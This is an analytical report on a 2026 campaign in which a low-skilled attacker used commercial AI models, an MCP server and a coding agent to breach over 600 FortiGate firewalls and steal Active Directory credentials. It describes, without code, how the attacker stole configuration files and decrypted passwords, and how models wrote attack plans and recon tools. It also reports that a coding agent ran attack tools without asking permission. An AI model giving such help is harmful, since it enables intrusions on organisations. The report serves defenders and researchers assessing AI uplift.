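# How commercial generative AI helped a low-skilled attacker breach 600 FortiGate firewalls

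## The breaches and the attacker in outline

In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal of limited skill used commercial generative AI to help break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall sits at the edge of an organisation's network and controls which traffic can enter and leave. Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls often also handle remote logins for staff working from home. An attacker who controls one is well placed to reach everything on the network behind it.

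CJ Moses, chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security, made the campaign public on 20 February in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a post on the security blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Amazon saw no sign that its own cloud was involved. Its threat-intelligence team had found a server holding the attacker's tools, which the attacker had left open to the public. The server also held AI-written attack plans, program code, and settings stolen from victims. Investigators usually have to reconstruct a break-in from traces on the victim's machines. Here they could read the attacker's own files, which makes the case unusually good evidence of what AI does for a criminal.

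### How the campaign ran

AWS dates the activity from 11 January to 18 February 2026. Its analysts first and last saw the two internet addresses the attacker worked from on those dates, so the range may not cover the whole campaign. Williams (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, describes the same attacker already using a publicly available AI attack tool in December 2025.

The attacker got in by guessing weak passwords. Every FortiGate has a management page where an administrator logs in to change its settings, and careful owners keep that page off the public internet. The attacker's programs searched for management pages that were exposed to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on them. A correct guess was enough if the owner did not require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. AWS saw no use of a FortiGate vulnerability, meaning a flaw in the product that lets an intruder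 get around the login, so an owner who had installed all of Fortinet's security fixes could still have been breached this way.

The attacker seems not to have cared who the victims were. AWS found no preferred industry, and the breached devices clustered in regions including Northern Europe, West Africa, the Caribbean, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia. Some clusters looked like the equipment of one large organisation, or of a managed service provider, a firm that runs computer systems for other companies. The number of victims may therefore differ from 600, because several firewalls may have had the same owner, and a single provider's firewall could lead to several of its customers.

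CyberInsider reported a larger number, from logs of one run in which the attacker's software worked through 2,516 targets in 106 countries. That figure includes networks the software only tried to log in to, whereas AWS counted devices it judged compromised.

The attacker copied the firewalls' configuration files, which hold each device's settings, and used the passwords in them to log in to the networks behind the firewalls. The attacker then identified the machines and services on those networks (reconnaissance) and spread from the first machine entered to others (lateral movement). The main target was Active Directory, the Microsoft system that holds an organisation's user accounts and decides who may access what. An intruder who copies its store of login credentials can pose as almost anyone in the organisation. AWS confirmed that the attacker did this at "multiple organizations" but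 gave no count, so the figure of 600 firewalls is little guide to how many networks the attacker took over completely.

The attacker also targeted backup servers. These tend to hold powerful passwords, because backup software needs access to everything it copies. Backups also matter in ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, because a victim with working backups can restore the files and refuse to pay. AWS therefore saw this targeting as possible preparation for ransomware, though it described no case in which the attacker went on to encrypt anything.

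### Why a stolen configuration file opens the network

A firewall's configuration file holds most of the information the firewall needs about the network it protects. According to AWS, the file contains administrators' passwords, remote users' passwords in a form an attacker can recover, a description of the network's layout, and the rules on which parts of the network may communicate with each other.

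The file can also give an attacker access to Active Directory. SentinelOne's *FortiGate Edge Intrusions* (2026), a security company's account of break-ins it investigated, explains that many owners give the firewall its own Active Directory account so that it can identify users and apply the right rules. The firewall needs the account's password for every lookup, so it stores the password with reversible encryption. Someone who takes the file can decrypt the password and log in to Active Directory as the firewall.

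In one of SentinelOne's cases, an intruder created an account on the firewall and within ten minutes had logged in to several servers as the network's chief administrator. In another, the intruder probably got in during late November 2025 and did little until February. SentinelOne found no sign that either intruder was the attacker in Amazon's report, and it thinks both probably got in through FortiGate vulnerabilities. The cases are still good evidence of how useful a stolen file is to an intruder, because its usefulness does not depend on how the intruder got it. They also show why outsiders know so little about most such break-ins, since the victims had kept too few firewall logs for anyone to establish exactly how and when the intruders got in.

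Reused passwords make a breach worse. In at least one of the networks that AWS examined, the attacker had the chief administrator's password in readable form, either because the organisation had also used it on its firewall or because it was weak.

Other attackers used similar methods. According to SecurityWeek's *Fortinet Responds to FortiBleed Campaign*, Fortinet warned in March 2026 that attackers were using AI to automate the search for targets and the guessing of passwords on poorly protected devices. FortiBleed was a much bigger campaign that relied on reused and leaked passwords. Greig (2026), in *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign*, reported in October that it had reached more than 86,000 FortiGate devices in 194 countries, and that some of the break-ins had led to ransomware. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, told owners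 in June to take well-established precautions: reset their passwords, require a second login factor and take management pages off the public internet.

### The attacker and the AI

AWS thinks the attacker was one person or a small group. It inferred that the attacker spoke Russian from extensive notes in the language, and that the motive was money from the indiscriminate choice of targets and the low level of sophistication. The motive is therefore only a reasonable guess. AWS wrote only that it knew of no link to a government-supported group. Cybersecurity Dive put this more strongly, reporting that Amazon does not believe the attacker works for the Russian government.

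AWS rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard attack tools and automate routine tasks, but struggled to adapt a tool or improvise when a plan failed, and moved on from well-defended networks to easier ones. "Low-skilled" here doesn't mean a complete beginner, so the case doesn't show AI turning an ordinary computer user into a hacker.

The attacker used large language models ("models" for short), the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, which write text and program code on request. They came from at least two commercial services, which anyone can use through an ordinary account, and were not built for crime. According to The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says*, Amazon did not name the services. Other researchers identified DeepSeek and Claude.

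The models wrote programs and drew up attack plans. Williams calls the programming "vibe coding", making software by describing it to a model, with little attention to the code itself. The attacker also built an MCP server, a program that passes data and tools to a model through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The server sent the models what the attacker had learned about a victim's network and collected their advice on what to do next. The attacker did some of the work through a coding agent, a model connected to a computer so that it can write files and run programs, with or without asking permission each time. This matters in a case like this one because a coding agent can itself take steps that a chatbot's user would have to carry out and might get wrong.

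### Uplift, and its three forms

How much AI helped the attacker is a question of uplift, the difference between what a person achieves with AI and what the same person would have achieved without it. Researchers use the word loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that in AI safety research it often means a gain in capability that may create or increase a risk, but that it also has a neutral sense covering any gain in performance. The paper objects that the word presumes an improvement before anyone has measured one, and it asks researchers to specify the AI system, the outcome, the people, and the comparison.

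The hard part of judging how much AI helped the FortiGate attacker is choosing a baseline. The fair one is the same criminal with a search engine and the free attack tools that security testers publish, many of which this attacker used anyway. AI developers recognise this in the rules they write for their own models. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts only the help a model gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Its threshold for cyberattacks is a model that helps a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. The FortiGate attacker discovered no new vulnerabilities, so the campaign against 600 firewalls would not have met that threshold.

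It helps to split uplift into three.

- **Skill** is doing what one could not do before, such as producing a working program without being able to write one.
- **Scale** is doing a thing to more targets, such as entering hundreds of networks instead of a handful.
- **Speed** is doing the same thing faster, such as getting an attack plan in minutes that would have taken a day to work out.

Gains in speed, scale and skill are hard to separate in practice. Someone who works faster can reach more targets in a month. An ordinary program can try passwords on thousands of firewalls without AI, so a long list of victims is weak evidence of uplift on its own. The evidence is stronger if the attacker could not have written or found such a program without a model's help, but in that case the scale came from a gain in skill. AWS judged that work on this scale would once have needed "a significantly larger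 and more skilled team", but it also concluded that the attacker's advantage lay in efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill. Both can be true if AI supplied simple programming and little else, and whether it did is one of the main questions to answer.

Scale has a formula. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines what it calls volume uplift as a ratio:

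volume uplift = (attempts with AI × attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts without AI × attackers without AI)

If AI let each attacker make five times as many attempts and also doubled the number of attackers, the volume of attacks would rise tenfold. The paper's model predicts increases in most of its scenarios, with the largest in phishing and data theft, and a decrease in one espionage scenario. The ratio counts attempts, whether or not they succeed. It also separates existing criminals doing more from new people becoming criminals, which discussions of "lowering the barrier" tend to merge. We can learn something about the first from one attacker's server, but almost nothing about the second.

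### What different kinds of evidence can answer

The files on that server are the most direct evidence of which programs the models wrote, what they advised, and where the attacker got stuck. Independent researchers examined the same server, so their findings can be used to check Amazon's and add details that Amazon left out. But nobody observed this attacker attempting the same campaign without AI, so the files provide no baseline for comparison.

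Other intrusions can partly fill that gap. The case for uplift weakens if criminals without AI had already done the same thing at the same scale. If others with AI have done harder things, this attacker's limits may be a poor guide to AI's. Moses has since reported on newer cases, in which criminals ran campaigns in October and November 2026 with ARTEX, an open-source system of AI agents for testing network security. Such comparisons are imperfect, though, because a difference between two intrusions may come from the people rather than the tools.

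Experiments address that problem directly. Researchers give some novices AI and others none, set them the same task, and compare the results. This is the best way to measure uplift in skill or speed, but it relies on practice tasks and volunteers rather than real victims and real criminals. Studies of the criminal underground follow actual offenders and can show how many adopt AI and what they use it for, which is relevant to the number of attackers in the formula. However, they rarely show what any one offender could have done without AI.

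## Programs the AI wrote for the attacker

Amazon's threat-intelligence team found the attacker's open server during routine work. According to AWS, it held unencrypted plans, passwords and victims' data alongside the tools. Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* reports that independent researchers found 1,402 files in 139 folders on the server. Many were stolen firewall backups, collections of passwords and scan results, so the count doesn't measure how much software the attacker had.

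Some of the most useful files for judging what AI contributed were source code, the text of a program as its author writes it. Source code usually contains comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. These are lost when the code is compiled, or translated into instructions the machine can run directly. An investigator who has only a compiled program from a victim's machine can therefore learn much less about who or what wrote it.

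Source code shows what a program can do, but not how often the attacker ran it or on which victims. AWS described the code without publishing any of it, so readers of its post can't check the description against the code.

### What the programs did

AWS found numerous scripts (short programs that automate a task) in several programming languages. Some organised the mass scans for firewalls. Checking a huge number of internet addresses for exposed management pages takes a program that divides up the work, runs many checks at once and collects the results.

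Other scripts automated VPN connections. A VPN (virtual private network) is an encrypted link that lets staff log in remotely, and FortiGate firewalls often handle these logins. With a stolen password, the attacker could connect as a staff member, but doing this by hand for hundreds of firewalls would take a long time.

The attacker's Python scripts extracted the few details an intruder would want from the stolen configuration files, decrypted the stored passwords and organised the results. The attacker probably didn't have to work out how to do the decryption. CyberInsider links two of the scripts to a weakness in Fortinet's password storage that has been in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities since 2019. This is consistent with AWS's finding that the attacker broke in without using a FortiGate vulnerability, because the scripts worked on files the attacker had already taken.

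Credential extraction tools collected more passwords. AWS describes several that the attacker used on backup servers, some of them scripts and others compiled programs, but doesn't specify which ones a model wrote. Dashboards brought the results together, which helps when one person has access to hundreds of networks and needs to see which ones are worth more time.

### The reconnaissance tool, step by step

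The program AWS describes most fully is a reconnaissance tool that the attacker used after connecting to a victim's network through the VPN. The tool had one version written in Python and another in Go, and it automated five steps.

1. It read the VPN's routing table, a list of the internal networks that the connection could reach.
2. It sorted those networks by size. AWS doesn't explain why, but a large network takes longer to search than a small one.
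3. It looked for services running on the machines in each network, such as websites and file sharing, using an existing open-source scanner.
4. It picked out the Windows machines that shared files and the domain controllers, which are the servers that run Active Directory.
5. It checked the web services it had found for known vulnerabilities, using a second open-source scanner, and produced a ranked list of targets.

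Most of the technical difficulty is in the third and fifth steps, where the attacker used free scanners written by other people. The attacker's own program started the scanners, passed results from one step to the next and sorted the output. Writing this kind of program, called glue code, takes some patience but no knowledge of hacking, and a model can produce it from a plain description.

Such a tool still lets one person handle more networks, because otherwise somebody has to read the scanners' output for each one and decide what to look at next. Security testers use the same scanners for legitimate work, so AWS warns defenders that finding traces of them doesn't prove a break-in.

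### Four signs that a model wrote the code

AWS pointed to four features of the reconnaissance tool's source code as signs of AI authorship. The first was comments that only repeat the name of the function they describe. A function is a named block of code that does one job. Suppose a library's software contains this:

```
# Counts the overdue books
def count_overdue_books(loans):
```

The comment on the first line adds nothing to the name on the second. An experienced programmer would leave it out or explain something that isn't obvious, such as why books due on a public holiday don't count as overdue. Models often write redundant comments like this, perhaps because the tutorials they were trained on are full of them.

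AWS also noticed that the design was very simple and that more effort had gone into formatting than function. It gave no example, but a program that prints neatly formatted tables and fails when it receives unexpected input would fit the description.

The third sign was that the tool read data by crude text matching. The data was in JSON, a widely used format that gives each value a label. Here is the same library record written twice:

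```
{"title": "Emma", "copies": 3}
{"title":"Emma","copies":3}
```

The two lines differ only in their spaces and mean the same thing. A program might find the number of copies by searching for the label, a colon and a space, then reading whatever follows. It would get 3 from the first line and nothing from the second. Text matching can fail like this without any warning, so the library's program might report that the library owns no copies of *Emma*. Such differences in spacing are common. By default, Python's standard JSON writer adds the spaces and Go's leaves them out. The reliable method is to read the value labelled "copies" with a JSON parser, which both languages include and which ignores the spacing.

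The last sign was in the code's compatibility shims, which are small stand-ins for functions that an older version of a programming language may lack. These shims duplicated functions already built into the language. They also had empty documentation stubs, which are placeholders for descriptions that a person who added them would usually fill in.

AWS added that the tool worked for this attacker but failed on unusual cases, which it considered typical of AI-written code that nobody has refined much.

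### How reliable the signs are

Research on detecting AI-written code gives some support to the first two signs. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Yotkova, Kastreva et al., 2026) tests about 30 features of code. The two most useful were the share of lines that are comments and the share of words in those comments that are verbs. The paper also cites earlier work which found that code by Claude 3 was often simpler in structure than human code, with a different pattern of comments.

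These features were still weak evidence. The researchers tested their detectors on programming languages and kinds of software that were missing from the training data. Versions that combined the two comment features with one other scored 63 to 64 on a scale where 100 is perfect and random guessing gets about 50. Detectors built on neural networks scored 95 to 98 on familiar material but 25 to 49 on this test. An attacker's scripts are also unlike most of the training samples, which were short solutions to programming problems.

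Yotkova and colleagues did find one feature that rarely misled them, ordinary prose mixed in with the code. A strict rule based on it wrongly flagged only about one in a thousand human-written samples in the training data, but it caught only about a tenth of the AI-written ones. Such prose can get into a program when someone copies a chatbot's whole answer. None of AWS's four signs is as distinctive.

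Detectors also go out of date. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) took 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one from each of seven AI systems, and tested whether three dedicated detectors and eight general-purpose models could tell the human and AI solutions apart. Two of the dedicated detectors labeled almost everything AI-written, and were right 50% of the time only because half of the samples in each comparison were AI-written. GPT-5-mini was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on which system had written the code. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 77% when it was told to examine comments, names and similar features first, although the same instruction helped Claude Sonnet 5. The sample is small and the AI systems in it are old, so the exact percentages don't carry over to the attacker's code. But the results suggest that examining comments and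 names doesn't reliably lead to the right answer. Drawing on research on ordinary text, *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) similarly warns that detectors trained on one family of models may fail on another's output.

The bigger problem with AWS's inference is that beginners also add pointless comments and match text when they should parse it, and AWS thought this attacker had limited ability. Research on student programmers shows how hard it is to tell AI-written code from human code. *Argus* (2026), a paper on cheating in programming courses, cites a study in which style checks flagged only 44% of the code that ChatGPT wrote, and 26% of the work students submitted for one course had a high number of style anomalies. Some of those students may have used AI, so 26% isn't a false-positive rate. *Argus* also cites evidence that detectors good at catching AI-written code tend to wrongly flag many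 human authors' work.

The four signs together are better evidence of AI authorship than one alone, but they are not independent, since a careless human programmer could easily leave two or three of them. The shims with empty descriptions are probably the hardest to explain without AI.

The attacker's server held AI-written attack plans, and Computing reports that it also held folders of Claude's output and records of the attacker's prompts. AWS therefore did not have to rely on style to establish that the attacker used AI, and it is safe to conclude that the attacker had models write programs. It is less certain which scripts a model wrote and how much the attacker changed them afterwards. Because analysts knew the attacker used AI, they could also have been too quick to attribute clumsy scripts to it.

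### AI's part in each stage of the attack

When an attacker has a model write a program that tries passwords, the model is used only to write the program. The program then runs on the attacker's server as fast as the server and the network allow. The model's provider could refuse the request for the program or notice it later, but it would see none of the login attempts. If the model tried the passwords itself, it would have to process every attempt or batch of attempts, which would be slower and more expensive and would give the provider many more chances to notice.

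Some commentary on the case blurs this difference. Rik Turner, an analyst at the research firm Omdia quoted by Williams, said AI greatly cuts the time it takes to change a single digit in a guessed password. Ordinary programs have done that almost instantly for decades. Computing and TechRadar's *Russian hacker uses multiple AI tools to break hundreds of firewalls* described the logins as brute force, which often means trying every possible combination. AWS reported the simpler method of trying passwords that people commonly reuse.

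AWS wrote that the attacker relied on AI in every phase, and that AI helped the attacker exploit exposed management pages and weak passwords at scale. But its passage on how the attacker searched for firewalls and logged in to them doesn't mention AI. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) stayed close to AWS's general claim but added that AI made the work quick. The French technology site Clubic went further, writing in *FortiGate* that the AI-written reconnaissance tools helped with the mass scanning and repeated login attempts. According to AWS, the attacker used the reconnaissance tool only after getting into a network, so the attacker can't have used it to find the firewalls.

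Accounts of lateral movement changed in a similar way. AWS described the attacker spreading through networks with well-known open-source tools. TechRadar wrote that AI-generated scripts enabled the spread. The OECD's *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, repeats this claim from a news article. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that AI tools helped the attacker break into Active Directory.

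The table sets AWS's specific statements beside what the code's style suggests and what the press added.

| Task | What Amazon expressly ties to AI | What follows only from the code's style | What only the press says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding devices | AI helped the attacker exploit exposed management pages at scale; no details | A model probably wrote the scripts that organised mass scans | AI-written reconnaissance tools helped with the scanning (Clubic) |
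| Trying logins | AI helped the attacker exploit weak passwords at scale; no details | Nothing: AWS lists no password-guessing program among the scripts that look AI-written | AI made exploiting simple passwords quick (Bloomberg); AI-written tools multiplied the attempts (Clubic) |
| Parsing stolen data | The attacker had AI's help with the Python scripts that parsed, decrypted and organised configuration files | A model probably wrote other parsers and the credential extraction tools | AI generated the Python scripts outright (TechRadar); some scripts were in Go (Computing) |
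| Reconnaissance | AWS calls the reconnaissance tool AI-generated | The four signs are the grounds AWS gives for calling it that | Nothing important beyond AWS's account |
| Lateral movement | Models wrote plans, with commands, for reaching more machines | Nothing specific: AWS lists no script for spreading among those that look AI-written | AI-written scripts enabled the spread (TechRadar, OECD); AI tools helped break into Active Directory (Cybersecurity Dive) |

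The evidence that AI wrote the attacker's programs is strongest for the middle of the attack, when the attacker had a lot of stolen data to process, and weak for the logins that let the attacker in. Press accounts of the lateral movement claimed more than their source supported, but they may still have been close to the truth, because independent researchers found that the attacker had let a coding agent run some attack tools without asking for permission.

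### Was this the work of a development team?

AWS wrote that the volume and variety of custom software "would typically indicate a well-resourced development team". Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, similarly said in CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* that the attacker had developed tools and automated operations in ways that would once have taken substantial resources and expertise. Amazon's analysts see many criminal operations, so their judgment of what is normal deserves some weight. But outsiders can't test the claim, because AWS didn't publish the number of programs or lines of code, or compare the toolkit with any others.

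The amount of code is also a poor measure of effort when a model writes it. Pointless comments and elaborate formatting make programs longer without making them do more. The reconnaissance tool existed in two languages. A human programmer might have had to write much of it twice, but a model can translate a short program in minutes. A well-resourced team would also be expected to test its tools on unusual cases, but The Record reported that the code worked under standard conditions and often failed in unexpected ones.

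The attacker also used software written by other people. Besides the open-source scanners, the server ran CyberStrikeAI, a free AI platform for security testing that first appeared in November 2025. According to *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, a report by the internet traffic monitoring company Team Cymru, the platform combines more than 100 existing security tools with software that coordinates them, and has its own dashboard. Team Cymru last saw it on the attacker's server on 30 January, in the middle of the campaign. AWS's post doesn't mention the platform, so it is unclear whether AWS counted any part of it as the attacker's own work.

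It is also unclear what the attacker did with CyberStrikeAI. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker used it to execute the attacks, but Team Cymru had weaker evidence. Team Cymru detected the platform on the server and had records of traffic between the server and FortiGate firewalls, but those records do not identify which program on the server was responsible. If the attacker did run the attacks through CyberStrikeAI, AI may have been involved more directly than by writing scripts, and the attacker's own programs would account for less of the campaign's scale.

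AWS's claim is more convincing as a warning to investigators than as an estimate of labour. Investigators have often treated a large collection of custom tools as a sign of a large or well-funded group. That inference is no longer safe, because this case shows that one person with a model can produce such a collection. But Nick Harris, chief information security officer at Assured, told Williams that the attacker had achieved "standard automation via custom tooling". A competent programmer working alone could have written scripts of that kind without AI, given enough time.

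It is harder to judge whether this attacker could have done so. AWS thought the attacker struggled with custom development but could already automate routine tasks, and several of the recovered scripts do little more than that. For the simplest scripts, AI may only have saved time. It probably made more difference to the reconnaissance tool, which had to connect several programs and interpret their results. AWS described no work the attacker did before using AI, so its estimate of what the attacker could do alone comes largely from files that AI helped produce.

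## Plans the AI wrote, and what happened when the attacker followed them

The models also wrote plans for the attacker. Those AWS found had step-by-step instructions, expected success rates, time estimates and "task trees" that ranked the possible next moves. According to Williams, the plans covered how to gain administrator control of Active Directory, where to look for passwords on its servers, how to identify an organisation's IT staff, and how to spread to more machines.

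### What a plan gives an inexperienced attacker

The attacker's reconnaissance tool could list the machines behind a firewall, but someone still had to decide which ones to attack, in what order and how. Experienced attackers recognise the machines that matter because they have seen many networks, while a novice with the same tools may not know which one to use first. A written plan helps by breaking a large goal into small tasks and giving the commands for each.

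A task tree organises those tasks with the goal at the top, the possible routes to it below, and each route divided into steps. Someone locked out of a house could draw one with three routes: getting a spare key from a neighbour, waiting for a flatmate who is on the way home, or calling a locksmith. If the neighbour doesn't answer the door, the person tries the next route. A novice with a single list of instructions would be stuck at that point.

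Researchers have used such trees to guide models through penetration testing, in which security specialists break into a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a system in which a model updates the tree after each test, judges which tasks are most likely to succeed and recommends the best one. The tree also keeps the model from losing track of what it learned earlier. Both benefits depend on updating the tree, and AWS doesn't say whether the attacker had the models do that after a failure.

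The plans referred to academic research on AI agents for hacking. AWS took this as a sign that the attacker kept up with the research, but AI models wrote the plans and may have added the references without being asked. AWS didn't name the papers, so outsiders can't check whether the plans used the papers' methods or only mentioned them.

The success rates and time estimates could have been the most useful part of the plans for a novice. Suppose one route has an 80% chance of working and takes 20 minutes to try, and another has a 50% chance and takes 10 minutes. Starting with the quick route takes 20 minutes on average, because the first attempt takes 10 minutes and half the time the attacker needs another 20. Starting with the slow route takes 22 minutes on average. The rule is to divide each route's chance of success by the time it takes and start with the highest result. An experienced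 attacker does something like this by feel, but a novice needs someone else to supply the numbers and gains nothing if they are wrong.

### Why the success rates need not be right

AWS didn't publish the rates in the AI's plans or compare them with what happened. CRN and Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026) listed the rates among the plans' contents but didn't discuss their accuracy. A model can produce a percentage that looks measured without having measured anything.

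Experiments from around the time of the campaign suggest that such numbers were usually too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three leading models attempt 100 programming tasks. Another copy of the same model reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The estimates averaged 61% to 77%, but the models had solved only 22% to 35% of the tasks. Before any work began, one model estimated its chance of success at 99% on average. Telling the reviewer to look for faults reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

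Even if a model overestimates its chance of success on every task by the same amount, its ranking of the tasks can still be useful. Kaddour and colleagues also measured how often a model gave a higher chance to a task it went on to solve than to one it failed. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. The estimates models made before starting did it 53% to 64% of the time, so their rankings were only somewhat useful.

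*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the same overconfidence in every model tested, although most could distinguish feasible tasks from infeasible ones somewhat better than chance. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models overestimated their success by 13 to 41 percentage points before starting, and small models overestimated the most. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), the model's confidence averaged 77% halfway through long tasks, but it completed only 31% of them.

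Small exaggerations of each step's chance of success compound when an attack takes several steps. If each of five independent steps has a 90% chance of working, all five will work 59% of the time. If the true chance for each step is 70%, that falls to 17%.

In most of these experiments, models predicted their own success at programming or finding information online. To write the attacker's plans, the model had to predict how a person would fare in a network, using only a description of it. It had no information on whether the owner had installed recent security fixes unless the attacker had found out, and it may have had little about the attacker's abilities. So its predicted success rates were probably no more reliable than those in the experiments, and may have been less so.

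The time estimates have similar problems. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models overestimated the time they needed for a task by a factor of four to seven. Newer models do better, but *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that their forecasts were still typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. In a preliminary test, two models also estimated that a skilled human would need three to four times as long as the models themselves would. AWS doesn't say whether the times in the attacker's plans were for a model, an expert or a novice.

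Models can sometimes correct their estimates of what they can do if they see results. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming jobs, which they could accept or decline. Each success earned a dollar and each failure lost a dollar, and the models could see how their earlier jobs had turned out. The models could do about half of the jobs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half, while GPT-4.1 went on accepting almost as many as before. The FortiGate attacker had plenty of failures to show the models, but AWS doesn't say whether the attacker showed them.

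Bad estimates do the most harm to an attacker who cares about one particular target. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step can alert the victim, so a model that could foresee its failures would be more useful to a criminal. This attacker had hundreds of other networks to try and could tolerate many failures.

### Two AI services and one victim's network

The attacker divided the work between two commercial AI services. The main one wrote programs, drew up plans and helped with day-to-day operations. The attacker used the other for more planning help when stuck inside a particular network. The division may have been looser than AWS's account suggests, because Cimpanu (2026) reports in *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices* that other researchers traced scripts to both services.

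AWS doesn't explain why the attacker used two services. The attacker may have wanted a second opinion, or one service may have refused some requests. Using both left each provider with only part of the evidence. Requests for scanning and data-processing scripts could come from an ordinary network administrator. A provider would have more reason for suspicion if it could also see the user asking another company's model how to get further into a network.

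AWS describes one such request, made during an intrusion. The attacker gave a model the complete internal layout of the victim's network, including the machines' names and addresses, the services running on them, and passwords the attacker had confirmed were valid. The attacker then asked for a step-by-step plan to break into further systems that their existing tools couldn't reach.

With this information, a model can suggest which password to try on which machine, or identify a backup server by its name, rather than only explain how attackers usually spread through a network. The request also gave the victim's working passwords to an AI company.

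The case is the clearest example in AWS's post of someone asking AI for help with a task they couldn't do. It would be strong evidence of uplift in skill if the plan had worked. But AWS doesn't report which of the two services received the request, what the response was, whether the attacker followed the advice, or whether they reached the other systems. There were probably more requests like it, because the attacker had built the MCP server for this purpose.

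### What the attacker recorded

The attacker kept notes on how the attacks went, and many of them record failures. AWS concluded from the notes that the attacker "largely failed" at anything beyond the simplest automated methods. The attacker hoped to use several known vulnerabilities, with catalogue numbers dating from 2019 to 2024, against machines inside the networks. According to the notes, this didn't work for three main reasons.

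- The owner had already patched the service, meaning that an update had removed the vulnerability.
- The port that the attack needed was closed. A port is a numbered channel through which a machine accepts connections for a particular service.
- The vulnerability didn't exist in the version of the operating system that the target was running.

In a final assessment of one victim, the attacker called the most important systems "well-protected" and found "no vulnerable exploitation vectors" (no weaknesses to exploit). AWS counts this organisation among the confirmed victims, so the attacker had caused it some harm but couldn't take over those systems. The Record noted that patches and other basic defences were repeatedly enough to make the attacker give up.

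The attacker did much better elsewhere and copied the complete Active Directory credential databases of several organisations. That is about as serious as a break-in gets, short of destroying data, though in at least one case the attacker had the chief administrator's password, which removed most of the difficulty. The results seem to have depended more on how well each victim had protected its network than on anything the attacker did differently.

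The notes are good evidence that the attacker tried these things and failed, because the attacker didn't expect investigators to read them and had no obvious reason to invent failures. CyberInsider reports that an independent analysis of the same server also found that the attacker failed against patched or well-defended systems and moved on.

We can't determine from the attacker's notes how often the attacker failed. AWS didn't publish the number of attempts or failures, and an attacker working through hundreds of networks may not write down every failure. Some notes describe what the attacker intended to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what happened.

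It is also unclear whether the attacker wrote all the notes. AWS found that the attacker used AI for "operational reporting", so a model may have written some of the assessments, possibly including the one that called a victim "well-protected". If so, that assessment may only summarize what the attacker's scanners found. A more skilled attacker might have found a way into the same network.

Claims of success in such notes need more checking than admissions of failure, since models tend to overrate work they have finished. For the credential thefts, there is evidence beyond the notes, as Williams reports that the server held stolen collections of passwords. But AWS attributed its finding about the Active Directory break-ins to an analysis of unnamed "public sources", and it doesn't mention examining any victim's systems.

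### Amazon's explanation for the failures

According to AWS, the models supplied technically accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't cope when a network differed from the plan. The attacker couldn't diagnose and fix a failed attack, think of another approach, or compile custom exploits. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and attackers often have to adapt its source code to the target before compiling it. When the standard approach failed, the attacker moved on to an easier network.

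The failures that AWS lists don't fully support this explanation. Debugging can't make an exploit work on a vulnerability that the owner has removed, so an expert would have failed too. An expert would probably have checked the target's version first and wasted less time, and might then have found another route. The notes also give a reason for each kind of failure, so either the attacker or a model had worked out what went wrong. AWS may have better evidence in files it didn't publish, but the published examples are stronger evidence that the attacker ran out of options than that they couldn't debug.

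The plans may also have been partly to blame. A plan can contain correct commands but be aimed at the wrong target or keep pursuing an approach that won't work. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed attempts by five AI systems for penetration testing. In 42%, the system lacked a tool or some knowledge, or used a tool incorrectly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but planned badly. Some systems forgot passwords they had found earlier, some committed to one approach too soon, and others kept gathering information without using it.

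Planning mattered most in the tests that resembled this attacker's work. On a practice network built around Active Directory, where a successful attack took five to ten steps, bad planning accounted for 79% of the failures. None of the five systems tested took over more than two of the network's five machines. Deng and colleagues then built a system that estimates how hard each attack route is and abandons routes that look hopeless. That system took over four of the machines.

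Deng and colleagues attribute the bad planning to the models' inability to judge how difficult a task is. Human testers judge difficulty by intuition built from experience, which the FortiGate attacker lacked, and the models of the time were a poor substitute for it. A novice with a current model might get further, because the models in that study are now several generations old.

AWS summed up the attacker in a series of ratings.

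| What AWS rated | Rating | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Skill without AI | Low to medium | Could run standard tools and automate routine tasks, but struggled with custom development and with solving problems during an attack |
| Reliance on AI | Extensive | Used AI for tools, plans, commands and reports |
| Scale | Broad | Breached devices in dozens of countries over a sustained period |
| Depth inside networks | Shallow | Failed repeatedly against well-defended or unusual networks and moved on |
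| Secrecy | Inadequate | Kept plans, passwords and victims' data unencrypted beside the tools |

Cybersecurity Dive took the attacker's trouble adapting plans as further evidence of "novice status", a harsher judgment than AWS's rating of low to medium skill.

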